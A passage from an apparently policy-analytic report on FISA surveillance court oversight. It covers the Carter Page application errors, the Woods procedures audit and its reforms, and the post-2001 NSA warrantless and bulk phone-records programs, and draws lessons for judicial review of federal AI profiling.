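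17. The FBI had evidence that Page played no part in changing the Republican Party's policy on Ukraine, contrary to what it had told the court.

The errors varied in importance, but all of them made the case against Page look stronger. If the agents had simply been careless, some mistakes should have favoured Page. The pattern does not prove that anyone meant to deceive the court, since people convinced of a theory may sincerely regard contrary evidence as irrelevant. Deliberate or not, the errors have the same effect on a judge who sees only the application.

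### Page's dealings with another agency

From 2008 to 2013, Page was an approved "operational contact" of another US agency, which the public version of the review does not name. In 2010 he told the agency about his meetings with a Russian intelligence officer, and the employee he spoke to thought he had described them candidly. The FBI later cited Page's contacts with the same officer as evidence that he was a Russian agent. A judge who knew about Page's relationship with the agency might have seen those contacts differently, because a secret Russian agent would have had good reason to conceal them. The relationship was directly relevant to Page's loyalties, though it would not have cleared him.

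The agency had sent the FBI a memorandum about Page on 17 August 2016, two months before the first application. In late September, the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked the lead FBI agent on the case whether Page had been a source for the agency. The agent replied that the contact was "dated", went back to Page's time in Moscow, and was outside the scope of the application. In fact, the relationship began after Page had left Moscow and overlapped with some of the events in the application. The lawyer accepted the agent's answer and left the relationship out of the application.

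The agent told the investigators that he had probably seen the memorandum but might never have reviewed it. The FBI's Woods file for the application also contained a note of a 2009 interview in which Page mentioned giving information to the agency. The judge could see none of this because he or she ruled on the application, not the file behind it.

The issue came up again in the spring of 2017, after Page told journalists that he had helped US intelligence. The FBI supervisor who was to swear to the third renewal wanted a definite answer before signing. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, emailed the agency's liaison officer, who recalled that Page had or still had a relationship with the agency and referred Clinesmith to the August memorandum. Clinesmith forwarded the reply to the Justice Department lawyer, who answered that there was "no need to carry it any further". Clinesmith later inserted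 the words "not a source" into the email and sent it to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed.

A judge could not have detected the alteration. The email was not part of the application, which did not mention the relationship, and Clinesmith had deceived the person who swore to its facts. The forgery only partly explains the omission, because the Justice Department lawyer had received the unaltered reply and could have asked for the memorandum it mentioned.

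Clinesmith was later convicted over the email (Lybrand, 2026, *Trump administration settles lawsuit with ex-Trump adviser Carter Page*). He pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement, and Judge James Boasberg, who was also the surveillance court's presiding judge at the time, sentenced him to a year's probation.

### Steele's record and Steele's source

The FBI had no independent evidence for Steele's specific claims about Page, so the judges had to rely on the FBI's description of Steele. The FBI told them that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The FBI agent who had handled Steele since 2013 told the inspector general that most of that reporting was uncorroborated and none of it had been used in a criminal proceeding.

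The handling agent had sent the lead agent a more modest description, which said that "some" of Steele's information had been corroborated. The lead agent used a stronger phrase from an analysts' memorandum. The analysts were referring to a corruption investigation into FIFA, football's world governing body, but had not read the case file. Steele had directed the FBI to someone whose information about the corruption helped start the investigation. Steele's own information did not appear in any indictment, search warrant or other court filing in the case, as far as the case agent and a prosecutor knew. FBI rules required the handling agent to approve the description of Steele, but nobody asked him to.

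Some officials thought "used in criminal proceedings" could cover a useful tip. James Baker, then the FBI's top lawyer, took the phrase to mean that the information had served as evidence or appeared in some other legal process, and a judge would probably have read it the same way. When the court's staff lawyer asked about Steele's network, the Justice Department gave more details about Steele's earlier career. The answer was relevant, but it gave the court another reason to trust Steele and did not correct the mistake.

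The Woods procedures were poorly suited to evidence from informants. They required the agent to document only that the application matched what the informant had told the FBI. They did not require a second source to confirm the claim, so an agent could follow the procedures and still give a judge false information.

Steele had not witnessed anything in his reports. He relied on one main source, who relied on other people. FBI agents interviewed the main source in January 2017, shortly after the first renewal, and heard an account that differed from Steele's in several important places. The source denied telling Steele in July 2016 that Page had met Sechin. Steele had attributed the allegation of a "well-developed conspiracy" to a person the source remembered speaking with only once, in a phone call of 10 to 15 minutes. The caller never gave a name, and the source recalled hearing of "nothing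 bad" in the contacts between Trump's team and the Kremlin. In later interviews the source described the material as "word of mouth and hearsay" and said that attempts to corroborate it had produced "zero".

In the second and third renewals, the FBI told the judges that it had interviewed this source to help corroborate Steele's reporting and had found the source "truthful and cooperative", but it did not mention the contradictions. The judges could easily have concluded that the source had confirmed Steele's reporting.

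The lead agent and a senior analyst had attended the interview, and the analyst had written a long summary of it. Lawyers from another part of the Justice Department had also attended parts of it. But the agent who helped prepare the second renewal sent its drafter only two brief references to the interview, and neither mentioned the main contradictions. Evans told the investigators that his office might have postponed the renewal if it had known.

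The FBI may have had grounds to doubt Steele's source. The analyst thought the source had minimised certain facts, and perhaps also their relationship with the person behind the conspiracy claim, but had not made up the whole account. Minimising could explain some of the contradictions, but it is also a reason to tell the judge about them. If the source was unreliable in the interview, the judge might well wonder how reliable they had been when talking to Steele.

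### Denials on tape

FBI informants recorded Page in August and October 2016, before the first application. In August Page said he had "literally never met" Manafort and that Manafort had not answered his emails. In October he denied meeting Sechin or Divyekin and said he did not know who Divyekin was.

An FBI lawyer asked the agents to send the Justice Department any statements from the October conversation that might help Page, and called these "probably the most important" part. The lead agent instead sent a summary without the key denials. The FBI then told the court that Page had offered no specific details to refute press reports of the meetings. The transcript in the Woods file contained the denials, so the two FBI employees who checked the application against the file should have noticed them.

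The Justice Department shared the blame for the renewals. Its lawyer received the October documents before the first renewal but did not change the old description, and acknowledged to the inspector general that the description should have changed. In June 2017 the lawyer received the August transcript in a 163-page document, took from it an incriminating remark about an "October Surprise," and did not read the rest.

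The judges knew that Page denied working with Russia, because the application mentioned his denials to the press and his letter to the FBI's director, James Comey. But a suspect who knows about an accusation has an obvious motive to deny it in public. Page's remarks to informants were better evidence, especially those from August, before he learned from the media that he was under investigation, though they might still have been lies. Papadopoulos was also recorded denying any collaboration, and the agents discounted his denial as a rehearsed answer. Evans thought the court should hear about a denial even if the FBI disbelieves it.

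### Bias and the decision to investigate

Peter Strzok, a senior FBI official on the case, had exchanged messages hostile to Trump with Lisa Page, an FBI lawyer unrelated to Carter Page. But the inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decisions to open the investigation and seek the wiretap. Strzok's supervisor decided to open the case after several days of discussion with other officials. The FBI's rules set a low threshold for starting an investigation, and the report about Papadopoulos met it. Steele's reports played no role in that decision because the agents had not yet seen them.

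This finding does not establish that nobody was biased. The investigators did not second-guess decisions that the rules left to officials' discretion. They found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who assisted with the applications, but were not satisfied with the agents' explanations. The agents often said that they could not remember why they had withheld a fact, or that they had not thought it important. Three separate, hand-picked teams had made basic errors in one of the FBI's most sensitive cases.

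Trump's supporters and some senior officials thought the review was too generous to the FBI. Attorney General William Barr said on the day of its release that the FBI had investigated a presidential campaign on "the thinnest of suspicions". John Durham, a federal prosecutor whom Barr had asked to examine the same events, publicly disagreed with the finding that the FBI had enough grounds to open the case as it did.

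Defenders of the investigation argue that the errors have received too much weight. The Associated Press's *Supreme Court won't revive ex-Trump aide's suit over secret surveillance* (2026) points out that surveillance of Page was a narrow part of the inquiry into the campaign and Russia. The special counsel Robert Mueller later concluded that Russia had interfered on Trump's behalf, but did not find enough evidence to establish a criminal conspiracy with the campaign. Yates told the inspector general's investigators that the first application was appropriate because Page had attracted the FBI's attention long before Steele's reports.

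Both arguments could be partly right, since the FBI could have had good reason to investigate the campaign and still have misled the court about Page. Whether it misled the court matters more for the design of a court, because a judge deciding on a wiretap depends on the accuracy of the application, whatever the merits of the wider investigation.

### The court's response and the Durham report

The court learned of some of the problems well before the inspector general's review appeared. In July 2018 the Justice Department wrote to the court about Papadopoulos's denials, Ohr's information and Steele's contacts with the press, but maintained that the remaining evidence was sufficient. The letter cited the interview with Steele's main source as support for Steele, because the department's lawyers still did not know what the source had said. By October 2019 the court had not formally replied.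 Department officials thought it might be waiting for the inspector general to finish.

Judge Collyer, who had approved the first application, responded publicly on 17 December 2019, eight days after the review came out. She wrote that the FBI's conduct raised doubts about the reliability of its other applications. She ordered the government to explain under oath, by 10 January 2020, how it was making sure that future applications would be accurate and complete. The order led to changes in how the FBI prepares applications.

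The Justice Department later conceded that the last two orders were not legally supported, Lybrand reports. Those orders covered 7 April to 22 September 2017, half of the time Page was under surveillance. The department did not concede this about the first two orders. Former officials who signed the applications have since said they would not have done so if they had known the extent of the problems, according to the Associated Press.

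The inspector general never ruled on whether the evidence met the legal standard, and declined in the review's summary to speculate about what the court or senior officials would have decided with complete information. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in Page's lawsuit, nevertheless says the review concluded that the warrants "lacked probable cause".

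Barr later made Durham a special counsel, and Durham published his own report in May 2023. He concluded that the FBI had no actual evidence of collusion between the campaign and Russia when it opened the case, and that it had been too ready to believe evidence that fitted its theory. On the applications, he found that the FBI had not corroborated a single substantive allegation in Steele's reports, and that some FBI staff had continued to seek renewals although they did not genuinely believe there was probable cause against Page.

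That last finding is more serious than most of the inspector general's because it concerns what people believed when they asked for the orders, not just what they forgot to pass on. But Durham's only conviction came from Clinesmith's guilty plea. Juries acquitted the two people he took to trial, including Igor Danchenko, Steele's main source, whom Durham had accused of lying to the FBI. Durham also suggested appointing an official to challenge each step in politically sensitive investigations. The official would do some of the work of an opposing lawyer and, unlike a judge or an amicus, would be inside the FBI, where the missing evidence was.

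### Page's lawsuit

Unlike most FISA targets, Page found out about the surveillance, because it was leaked to The Washington Post, which reported it in April 2017. He sued the government and eight officials, including Comey and Clinesmith, in November 2020.

A federal judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because Page had not sued the people who carried out the surveillance. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2025 on the separate ground that Page had sued too late. According to the Department of Justice brief, the time limit for the claim against the United States is two years from the plaintiff's first reasonable opportunity to discover the violation, or six months after an agency denies the claim. The rule was hard on Page because the public did not learn about most of the errors until December 2019, and he sued less than a year later.

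The government settled its part of the case in April 2026 for $1.25 million. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines ex-Trump campaign aide Carter Page's effort to revive lawsuit*, the settlement covered only a claim under the PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law that allows some suits against the government over misuse of surveillance. On 15 June 2026, the Supreme Court refused to revive the claims against the officials.

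Page received money but not a trial at which officials had to answer for the applications. His settlement is also a poor guide to what other targets could expect, because he had once advised Trump, whose administration paid him. A month earlier, the administration had reached a similar settlement with Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. A person wrongly profiled by a federal AI system would probably have no leak to alert them and no allies in the government.

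### What a more sceptical judge could have caught

The applications contained signs of some of the errors. The FBI stated that Steele had probably not been Yahoo's direct source, even though the article cited a "well-placed Western intelligence source". A judge could have asked whether anyone had checked this with Steele, and the inspector general found no record that anyone had. A judge who read that Steele's main source was "truthful and cooperative" could also have asked what the source had said about Page.

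But a judge's questions might not have been enough. A senior Justice Department lawyer asked how the FBI could be sure about the Yahoo article, and was told that Steele had spoken only to the FBI and a business associate. The FBI's own file contradicted that. The lawyer who asked about Page's relationship with the other agency also got a wrong answer. To do better, a judge would have needed some reason to suspect that underlying documents existed, such as the agency's memorandum or the summary of the interview, and would then have had to demand them.

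A legal duty to disclose unfavourable facts would not have solved the problem either, because the court's rules already required the government to include all material facts. The similar duty Congress added to FISA in 2024 may make agents more careful, but it still depends on the people building the case to recognise the evidence against it.

Repeated approval also did not add much protection. When Boente approved the second renewal, he knew that two judges had already found probable cause, and Rosenstein took some reassurance from the three judges and many officials who had come before him. All of them had relied on largely the same facts from the same investigators, so if the first judge received a misleading account, review by three more judges did not make it more reliable. The FBI's lead agent usually checked only the new facts in a renewal, although the rules required him to verify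 the old ones again.

The need for a judge's approval did restrain the FBI in some ways. Because of it, government lawyers stopped the first attempt to wiretap Page in August 2016. The agents were also interested in wiretapping Papadopoulos, but the FBI's lawyers did not support the idea and the FBI did not apply. The court's approval statistics omit both decisions. If the agents had needed only a supervisor's permission, they might have started listening to Page two months earlier and to Papadopoulos as well.

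The case therefore shows that the four judges could not reliably detect a selective account from the account alone. It does not show that they were careless, that judges are useless, or how common the problem was. Page's applications were unusually important politically, and an unusual number of senior people read them, so only a wider audit could establish whether routine applications were better or worse.

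The errors came to light because the inspector general's staff could read the FBI's files and question its employees. But the staff worked for the executive branch, and they published their findings more than two years after the surveillance had ended. The judges were independent of the executive branch but did not have the files.

A court for federal AI would face the same division unless Congress gave its staff access to the agency's records. Suppose an analyst asks to profile a protest organiser who is said to be in contact with a violent group, and the AI system has also retrieved messages in which the organiser refused to deal with that group. If the analyst leaves those messages out, the request will look strong to the judge. But the system can log everything it retrieves, and a court lawyer with access to the log could find the missing messages before the judge rules.

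## Whether other applications had the same faults, and what was reformed

Carter Page's case might have been an exception. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, began auditing how the FBI prepared applications in less famous cases. The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications, all targeting U.S. persons, from the five years to September 2019. Those offices had submitted more than 700 in that period, and the FBI as a whole had submitted 3,399.

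For each statement in an application, the auditors looked for a supporting document in the Woods file, which the FBI's Woods procedures require. If an application said a target had flown home from a particular country in May, the file should have contained a record showing that country and that month. The FBI had introduced the procedures in 2001 after the surveillance court raised concerns about errors in 75 terrorism applications, so the audit also tested whether an earlier reform had worked.

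### Four missing files and problems in the other 25

The early results were bad enough that the inspector general published them before finishing the audit. As Horowitz reported in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020), the FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29 applications, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported facts in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and a range from fewer than five to about 65.

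Some of the failures resembled those in the Page case. About half of the applications used information from FBI informants, and the files for many of these lacked the required confirmation that the application described the informant accurately. Nobody had asked Christopher Steele's handler for that confirmation either. Several agents told the auditors that when they renewed an application, they checked only the new facts. The lead agent in the Page case had usually done the same. In one case, errors from the first application reappeared in every renewal.

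The FBI could have discovered much of this itself. FBI and Justice Department lawyers had already reviewed 42 applications from the same eight offices and found about 390 problems in 39 of them. They found these problems even though the offices knew in advance which applications would be checked, which gave agents time to collect missing documents. But Horowitz found that nobody at FBI headquarters had combined the results to see whether the Woods procedures were working.

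### What the auditors did not check

A gap in a Woods file does not prove that a statement is false, since the supporting document may be elsewhere in the FBI's records, which the auditors did not search. They also did not assess whether an error was important, or whether a judge who knew about it would have refused the order.

A more serious limitation is that they did not look for facts the FBI had left out. Most of the significant errors in the Page applications were omissions, which the Woods procedures cannot detect. An agent who accurately quotes a target's incriminating remarks but leaves out the target's denials can still have a perfect Woods file.

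The auditors also chose the sample to cover a range of offices and cases rather than at random, so its error rate can't be used to estimate the rate in the other 3,370 applications. They had planned to examine renewals in more depth, but the pandemic prevented it.

### The Justice Department's count

On 3 April 2020 the court ordered the government to determine whether the 29 applications contained material errors, and whether any of those errors invalidated an order. FBI lawyers searched case files and databases for the missing support. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division then sorted the remaining errors by whether they were material, meaning that the misstatement or omission could have influenced the judge's decision on probable cause. For each material error, they considered whether the rest of the evidence still justified the order.

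The department reported the results to the court in three stages:

| Date in 2020 | Applications covered | Material errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 14 | 1 | 63 |
| 29 July | The other 15 | 1 | 138 |
| 28 October | Further errors in the same 29 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 4 | 205 |

The 209 errors were in 27 applications, and the four material ones were in three of those. In one application, the FBI said the target had expressed support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had done so to provoke a reaction from the police. In another, it said the target supported a particular group when the evidence showed only support for a cause. The FBI also gave a date for a target's use of a financial account although some of its evidence was several years older, and it left out the required statement about an informant's reliability.

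According to the Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020), a witness had said that the target of one application was becoming more sympathetic to radical Muslim causes, but the FBI reported this as sympathy for a named terrorist group. The difference was material because the government had to show that the target was an agent of that group. The department concluded that the order was still valid because the application contained significant other evidence from the same period. It blacked out the details in the public version, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

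Of the 205 errors that the department considered immaterial, 38 were typographical and 42 were wrong dates. In 93 cases the application departed from the source document in some other way, in 15 it attributed information to the wrong kind of source, and in 17 the FBI found no supporting document. Some of these errors could have interested a judge. For example, one application stated that the target had returned from the country whose spies the FBI was worried about, but the Woods file showed a trip to a country on another continent.

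### The final audit

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General published its full results in September 2021 in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures*. Besides the 209 errors, it counted another 209 statements in the same applications whose proper supporting document was missing from the Woods file, though the FBI later found support elsewhere. The matching totals are a coincidence. Together they amount to 418 failures to follow the procedures, or about 14 per application.

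The FBI had meanwhile inventoried the Woods files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 files, or 2.6 percent, were missing or incomplete. In November 2020, in a proceeding about the FBI's accuracy, the government told the court that the FBI had "accounted for" all of its files. This again gave the judges an incomplete account, since it left out how many files agents had had to rebuild. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the court could not tell from it how poorly the FBI had complied.

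### Small errors or a careless system

The Justice Department regarded the results as reassuring. Of the roughly 6,771 factual statements in the 29 applications, about 3 percent were wrong or unsupported, and only about one in 1,700 had a material error. In August 2020, John Demers, then head of the National Security Division, said in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* that the findings and the reforms "should instill confidence" in the FBI's use of FISA. The department had reported two material errors by then, and it reported two more that October.

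The results look worse when counted by application, which is what a judge approves or refuses. The average application contained more than 230 factual statements, so an error rate of 3 percent meant about seven errors per application. Three of the 29 applications, or about one in ten, had at least one material error. Even if the sample had been random, it was so small that the true share of applications with material errors could have been anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent.

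The inspector general's staff objected to how officials described the errors. In July 2020 the FBI had cited misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples of the 201 immaterial errors then known, but 124 of them were of other kinds. One field office complained that agents were wasting effort on "picture perfect Woods binders". In 30 cases FBI field staff said something was not an error and the department's lawyers later decided it was. One office dismissed as "subjective" a problem that the lawyers eventually classified as a material omission.

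The FBI denied that it tolerated errors, and pointed out that the court itself had asked which ones were material. This was a fair point, because a long list of errors is hard to use if a misspelling counts as much as a false accusation. Adam Klein, then chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog agency, made a similar argument in *Chairman's White Paper* (Klein, 2021). He recommended that reviewers report typographical errors separately and distinguish errors in facts that support probable cause from the rest. Klein had read 19 of the 29 applications, all from terrorism cases, and noted that each described conduct beyond speech and other activities protected by the First Amendment. But he had not seen the underlying evidence, so, much like a judge, he could not check the applications against it.

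The department is probably right that most of the errors were too small to change a decision. But the lawyers who decided this worked in the office that had drafted and filed the applications, and neither they nor the auditors set out to search all 29 case files for evidence in the targets' favour. The audit therefore showed that the FBI was careless with its paperwork in ordinary cases, but not whether it was as one-sided in those cases as in Page's. A judge could have noticed the missing statement about the informant's reliability by reading the application, but would have needed the FBI's documents to find the other three material errors.

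### The court's orders and its outside adviser

When Judge Collyer issued her order in December 2019, FBI Director Christopher Wray had already ordered more than 40 changes, 12 of which concerned FISA applications. The court appointed David Kris, a former head of the National Security Division, as amicus to assess the government's response to the order. Kris found the response insufficient, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Misc. 19-02 Scheduling Order* (2020).

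Kris suggested, among other things, that field agents swear to the facts in an application. An official at headquarters had usually done so, without knowing the case in depth. In Page's third renewal, that official was the supervisor whom Kevin Clinesmith deceived with an altered email. The government generally agreed with most of Kris's proposals, and in July 2021 case agents became the main people who swear to the facts.

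A judge who holds a hearing can now question someone who knows the investigation and risks prosecution for lying. That should help with gaps the judge already suspects. It would help less when an agent sincerely believes in the case and doesn't see why a contrary fact matters. The lead agent in the Page investigation knew the case well and still gave the department's lawyer a misleading answer about Page's work for another agency.

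The court also required the department to report the results of its accuracy reviews twice a year. These reports show how often similar applications have been wrong, though not whether the one under review is accurate. A judge who knows that one in ten of those applications had a material error has good reason to ask for more evidence.

### New checks inside the FBI and the Justice Department

Since April 2020, department lawyers have sent the case agent a memorandum at the start of each application. It covers common problem areas, including any work the target has done with another government agency and anything the target has said that casts doubt on the accusation. An agent who had addressed those two points properly in 2016 would have had to disclose several of the facts missing from Page's applications.

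The FBI also began requiring new certifications. Agents and supervisors who renew an application must certify that they have rechecked the old facts, and supervisors must certify that DOJ lawyers have received all information that might reasonably call the application into question. The certifications may make people more careful, but they tell the judge little, since a signature doesn't show how thoroughly the supervisor reviewed the file. In its 2021 audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no significant change in how supervisors carried out and documented their reviews. A signature on a form had been enough since at least 2011. The auditors kept their recommendation on supervisors' reviews open, along with four others out of ten.

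Other changes made the applications easier to check. Agents must now identify each statement that needs a supporting document, for instance by numbering it, and keep a separate Woods file for every renewal. In July 2021 the FBI introduced indexed electronic files, which lawyers elsewhere can inspect. Under the old system, some agents removed documents from a file when they renewed an application, and some files disappeared after an agent moved to another office.

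The department's lawyers already carried out accuracy reviews before the Page scandal, and had covered 395 applications from 2015 to 2018, according to Klein. But they generally looked only at the supporting documents that the FBI gave them. After the scandal, the department decided to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would review. In May 2020 it began "completeness reviews", in which lawyers search the underlying case for material facts that the application omits. They had reviewed 95 applications this way by March 2021.

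Completeness reviews are the reform best suited to the errors in the Page case. But the lawyers normally do them after the judge has approved the surveillance, so the order may have expired by the time they finish, though a review can still influence a renewal. Klein proposed reviewing the most sensitive cases as soon as possible after approval. He also proposed "red teams", groups of officials who would look for flaws in their own side's case before the government files the application. Because reviewing applications by hand takes the lawyers so much time, Klein urged Congress to pay for automated tools.

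### What Congress changed in 2024

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which mainly concerned Section 702 and searches of data already collected. But it also changed the rules for individual applications, and several of the changes correspond to failures in the Page case.

One reform is the duty to disclose facts that might clear the target. It is more specific than the court's existing rule on material facts and has the force of a statute, but the judge still has no independent way to check whether agents have complied.

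Congress also restricted two kinds of evidence. The government may use information that a political organisation produced or paid for only if the application identifies the organisation and the government has corroborated the information. An application that relies on a news report must identify the report's author and publisher. The rule on political organisations would probably have kept Steele's claims out of Page's later renewals, when the FBI had learned more about who was paying Steele. But these rules are narrow and wouldn't apply to an equally unreliable informant with no political backer.

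The staff lawyer's written analysis, compulsory since 2024, helps when a weakness is visible in the application, as with the missing statement about an informant. Page's renewals all went to new judges, but a rule that Klein had recommended in 2021 now sends extensions back to the original judge where practicable. That should also help, because a judge who remembers the first application can ask why the FBI has dropped a claim, or why 90 days of listening have produced so little.

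The act did less to bring outside lawyers into individual cases, because its presumption in favour of an amicus covers only the yearly review of Section 702. The applications to surveil Page probably would not have qualified for an amicus under the older rule on novel questions of law, because their faults were factual. Even if the court had appointed one, an amicus who saw only the application could have challenged its reasoning but could not have known about the documents missing from it.

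### Whether accuracy has improved

All 29 applications predate the reforms, so the 2021 audit cannot show whether the reforms worked. The FBI's general counsel, Jason Jones, wrote that September that the bureau's messages to staff had significantly improved compliance, but he gave no error rate. By then, the department's lawyers had told the court that they had checked 30 applications for accuracy and 42 for completeness in the six months to February 2021. The inspector general's summary of that filing does not include how many errors they found.

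In a separate set of 30 accuracy reviews, department lawyers found material errors or omissions in two applications, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*. The department again decided that probable cause existed in both cases. These reviews also concerned applications from before the reforms, so they provide a baseline for any later results.

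The court's yearly statistics can't be used as an error rate, because the rise in changes and refusals in 2025 could reflect either stricter judges or worse applications. The Justice Department and the FBI committed to reviewing their 2021 accuracy rules after the end of 2022 and every five years after that. To measure the reforms' effect properly, an inspector general would have to check a random sample of applications filed since July 2021 against the full case files.

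## Surveillance outside the court after 2001, and the court's approval of bulk phone records

In October 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to conduct surveillance inside the United States without the surveillance court's approval. Over the next six years, the government brought this surveillance under court orders one part at a time. In the process, the court's judges approved the collection of nearly all Americans' phone records. An appeals court later found that Congress had not permitted this collection.

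### Surveillance without the court, 2001 to 2007

Bush's authorisation allowed the NSA to intercept the contents of certain international calls and emails, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). It also allowed the NSA to collect metadata in bulk, meaning information about calls and internet messages other than their contents, such as the two numbers on a call, its time and its length. Bush renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days until 2007, each time finding that the emergency continued.

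FISA seemed to forbid this. Congress had made it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance without statutory authority, and had declared FISA and the criminal wiretap law the only lawful ways to do it. The administration made two arguments that the surveillance was legal. John Yoo of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued in secret memoranda that Congress could not restrict the president's power as commander in chief to gather intelligence about an enemy in wartime. In January 2006 the department published a second argument, that Congress had in effect approved the surveillance when it authorised military force against those responsible for the attacks, because listening to the enemy is a normal part of using force.

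The second argument is weak because FISA already had a rule for wartime, which let the president order surveillance without a judge for 15 days after Congress declared war. That limit would make little sense if any authorisation of force suspended the court's role indefinitely. Yoo's argument is a bigger problem for anyone drafting a statute, since a president who accepted it could set aside an AI law too. In 2009, the inspectors general of five agencies criticised the legal memoranda behind the program, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

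Until the program became public, only one of the court's 11 judges knew about it at a time. Officials briefed the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, in early 2002, and then his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. The other judges kept ruling on individual wiretaps. Outsiders could not detect the program from the court's yearly statistics either. The court's first recorded denials, in 2003, might have suggested stricter oversight, but the program, which affected far more people, never came before it.

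The first serious resistance came from inside the executive branch, out of public view. In 2003, new lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel re-examined Yoo's work and concluded that they could not defend parts of the program. In March 2004, with Attorney General John Ashcroft in hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify that the program was lawful. Two White House officials tried and failed to get Ashcroft's approval at the hospital. Bush renewed the program anyway. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign, and Bush then stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata.

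In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails without court orders. Judge James Robertson resigned from the surveillance court within days. He gave no public reason, but associates told The Washington Post that he worried the program had tainted the court's work.

The phone companies were also worried. They had been giving the NSA their customers' calling records. The Times had not reported this, but USA Today was now investigating it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the companies' concern led the government to seek a court order compelling them to hand over the records, which it obtained in May 2006. In January 2007 a judge on the court also approved orders covering the interception of international communications, and Bush let the original authorisation lapse. Congress later replaced those orders with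 legislation that became Section 702.

For more than four years, the government secretly bypassed the court, and the one judge who knew could not rule on surveillance that the government never submitted for approval. Government lawyers, journalists and nervous companies did more than the court to end the practice. An agency that runs AI on its own data does not need a company's help, so an AI law would need another way to expose uses that never reached a judge, such as automatic logs that someone outside the agency can read.

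### How every phone call became "relevant"

Until 2004 the court had ruled only on surveillance of particular people, places, accounts or devices. That year, after Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, the government asked the court to authorise it under a part of FISA that covers devices for recording the addresses of messages. The law required the information to be relevant to an ongoing investigation. Judge Kollar-Kotelly accepted that only a very small share would be directly relevant, but reasoned that the NSA needed the rest to find that share, and that she should defer to the judgement of senior officials. She approved the request in July.

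Her order allowed the NSA to collect metadata only from channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages, and it barred analysts from looking more than two steps from a suspect's account.

The government used a different law for phone records, Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. The original 1998 version let the FBI obtain records from only four kinds of business, including vehicle rental firms, and required specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. After September 11, Congress extended the law to "any tangible things" and dropped the requirement of individual suspicion. In March 2006 it added a requirement that the government show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Members of Congress debated this wording in public while executive branch lawyers were secretly planning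 to use the law to collect the calling records of the whole country.

The government applied to the court that May. Its argument had four steps:

1. Terrorists' calls are somewhere among the billions of calls that pass through the United States, but investigators do not know which ones they are.
2. The NSA can find them by "contact chaining", which means starting from a suspicious number, listing the numbers in contact with it, and then listing those numbers' contacts.
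3. Contact chaining works only if the NSA has already stored a very large archive of calls.
4. The whole archive is therefore relevant to the FBI's terrorism investigations, although most of the people in it have nothing to do with terrorism.

The last step is weak because it treats records as relevant if they help find other relevant records. Bank transactions or location data would pass the same test if an analyst had a method that needed them in bulk. A federal AI system could be such a method, since it can look for patterns in far more data than a person could read.

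The application relied heavily on Kollar-Kotelly's decision but left out several difficulties that an opposing lawyer would probably have raised. The internet program took data from selected channels, while the phone program would take nearly everything and let analysts go three steps from the starting number. Section 215 concerned records for the FBI, but these would go to the NSA. The phone companies would also have to hand over new records every day, and the government cited nothing in Section 215 that allowed an order for records that did not yet exist. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids phone companies to share customer records with the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include a Section 215 order. The Board found that the government did not raise this problem with the court until late 2008.

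Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006 in a ten-page order. The court renewed the program about every 90 days, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning for it until August 2013.

### Thousands of unapproved numbers

The judges had allowed the collection partly because the government promised strict rules for using the records. Before analysts could search the archive for a phone number, a designated NSA official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a listed terrorist organisation. This standard, which is lower than probable cause, requires specific facts that would make a sensible person suspect a link. As with FISA wiretaps, activity protected by the First Amendment could not alone justify searching for a U.S. person's number.

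On 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers attended an NSA briefing that covered the agency's "alert list", the department later told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. NSA software compared each day's incoming phone records with the numbers on this list, which were of interest to the agency's analysts. On 15 January the list contained 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the standard, according to a March 2009 order by the court. The NSA was therefore checking about 15,900 unapproved numbers, or 89 percent of the list, against Americans' phone records. It had made such checks every day since the program came under the court's supervision in 2006.

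The government found other violations around the same time:

| Period | What happened | Unapproved numbers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 to January 2009 | The alert list checked incoming records daily | About 15,900 on 15 January 2009 |
| May 2006 to February 2009 | A second automated tool searched the records | Not given in the order |
| Five days in April 2008 | 31 analysts searched the archive without realising it | 2,373 |
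| Reported in December 2008 | One analyst had not installed the corrected software | 5 |
| December 2008 to January 2009 | Two analysts searched despite the correction and new training | 280 |

The NSA had also given the court false descriptions of the alert list. In August 2006 it reported that it had vetted all 3,980 numbers then on the list. The lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the mistake. The NSA gave similar descriptions in every later report up to December 2008.

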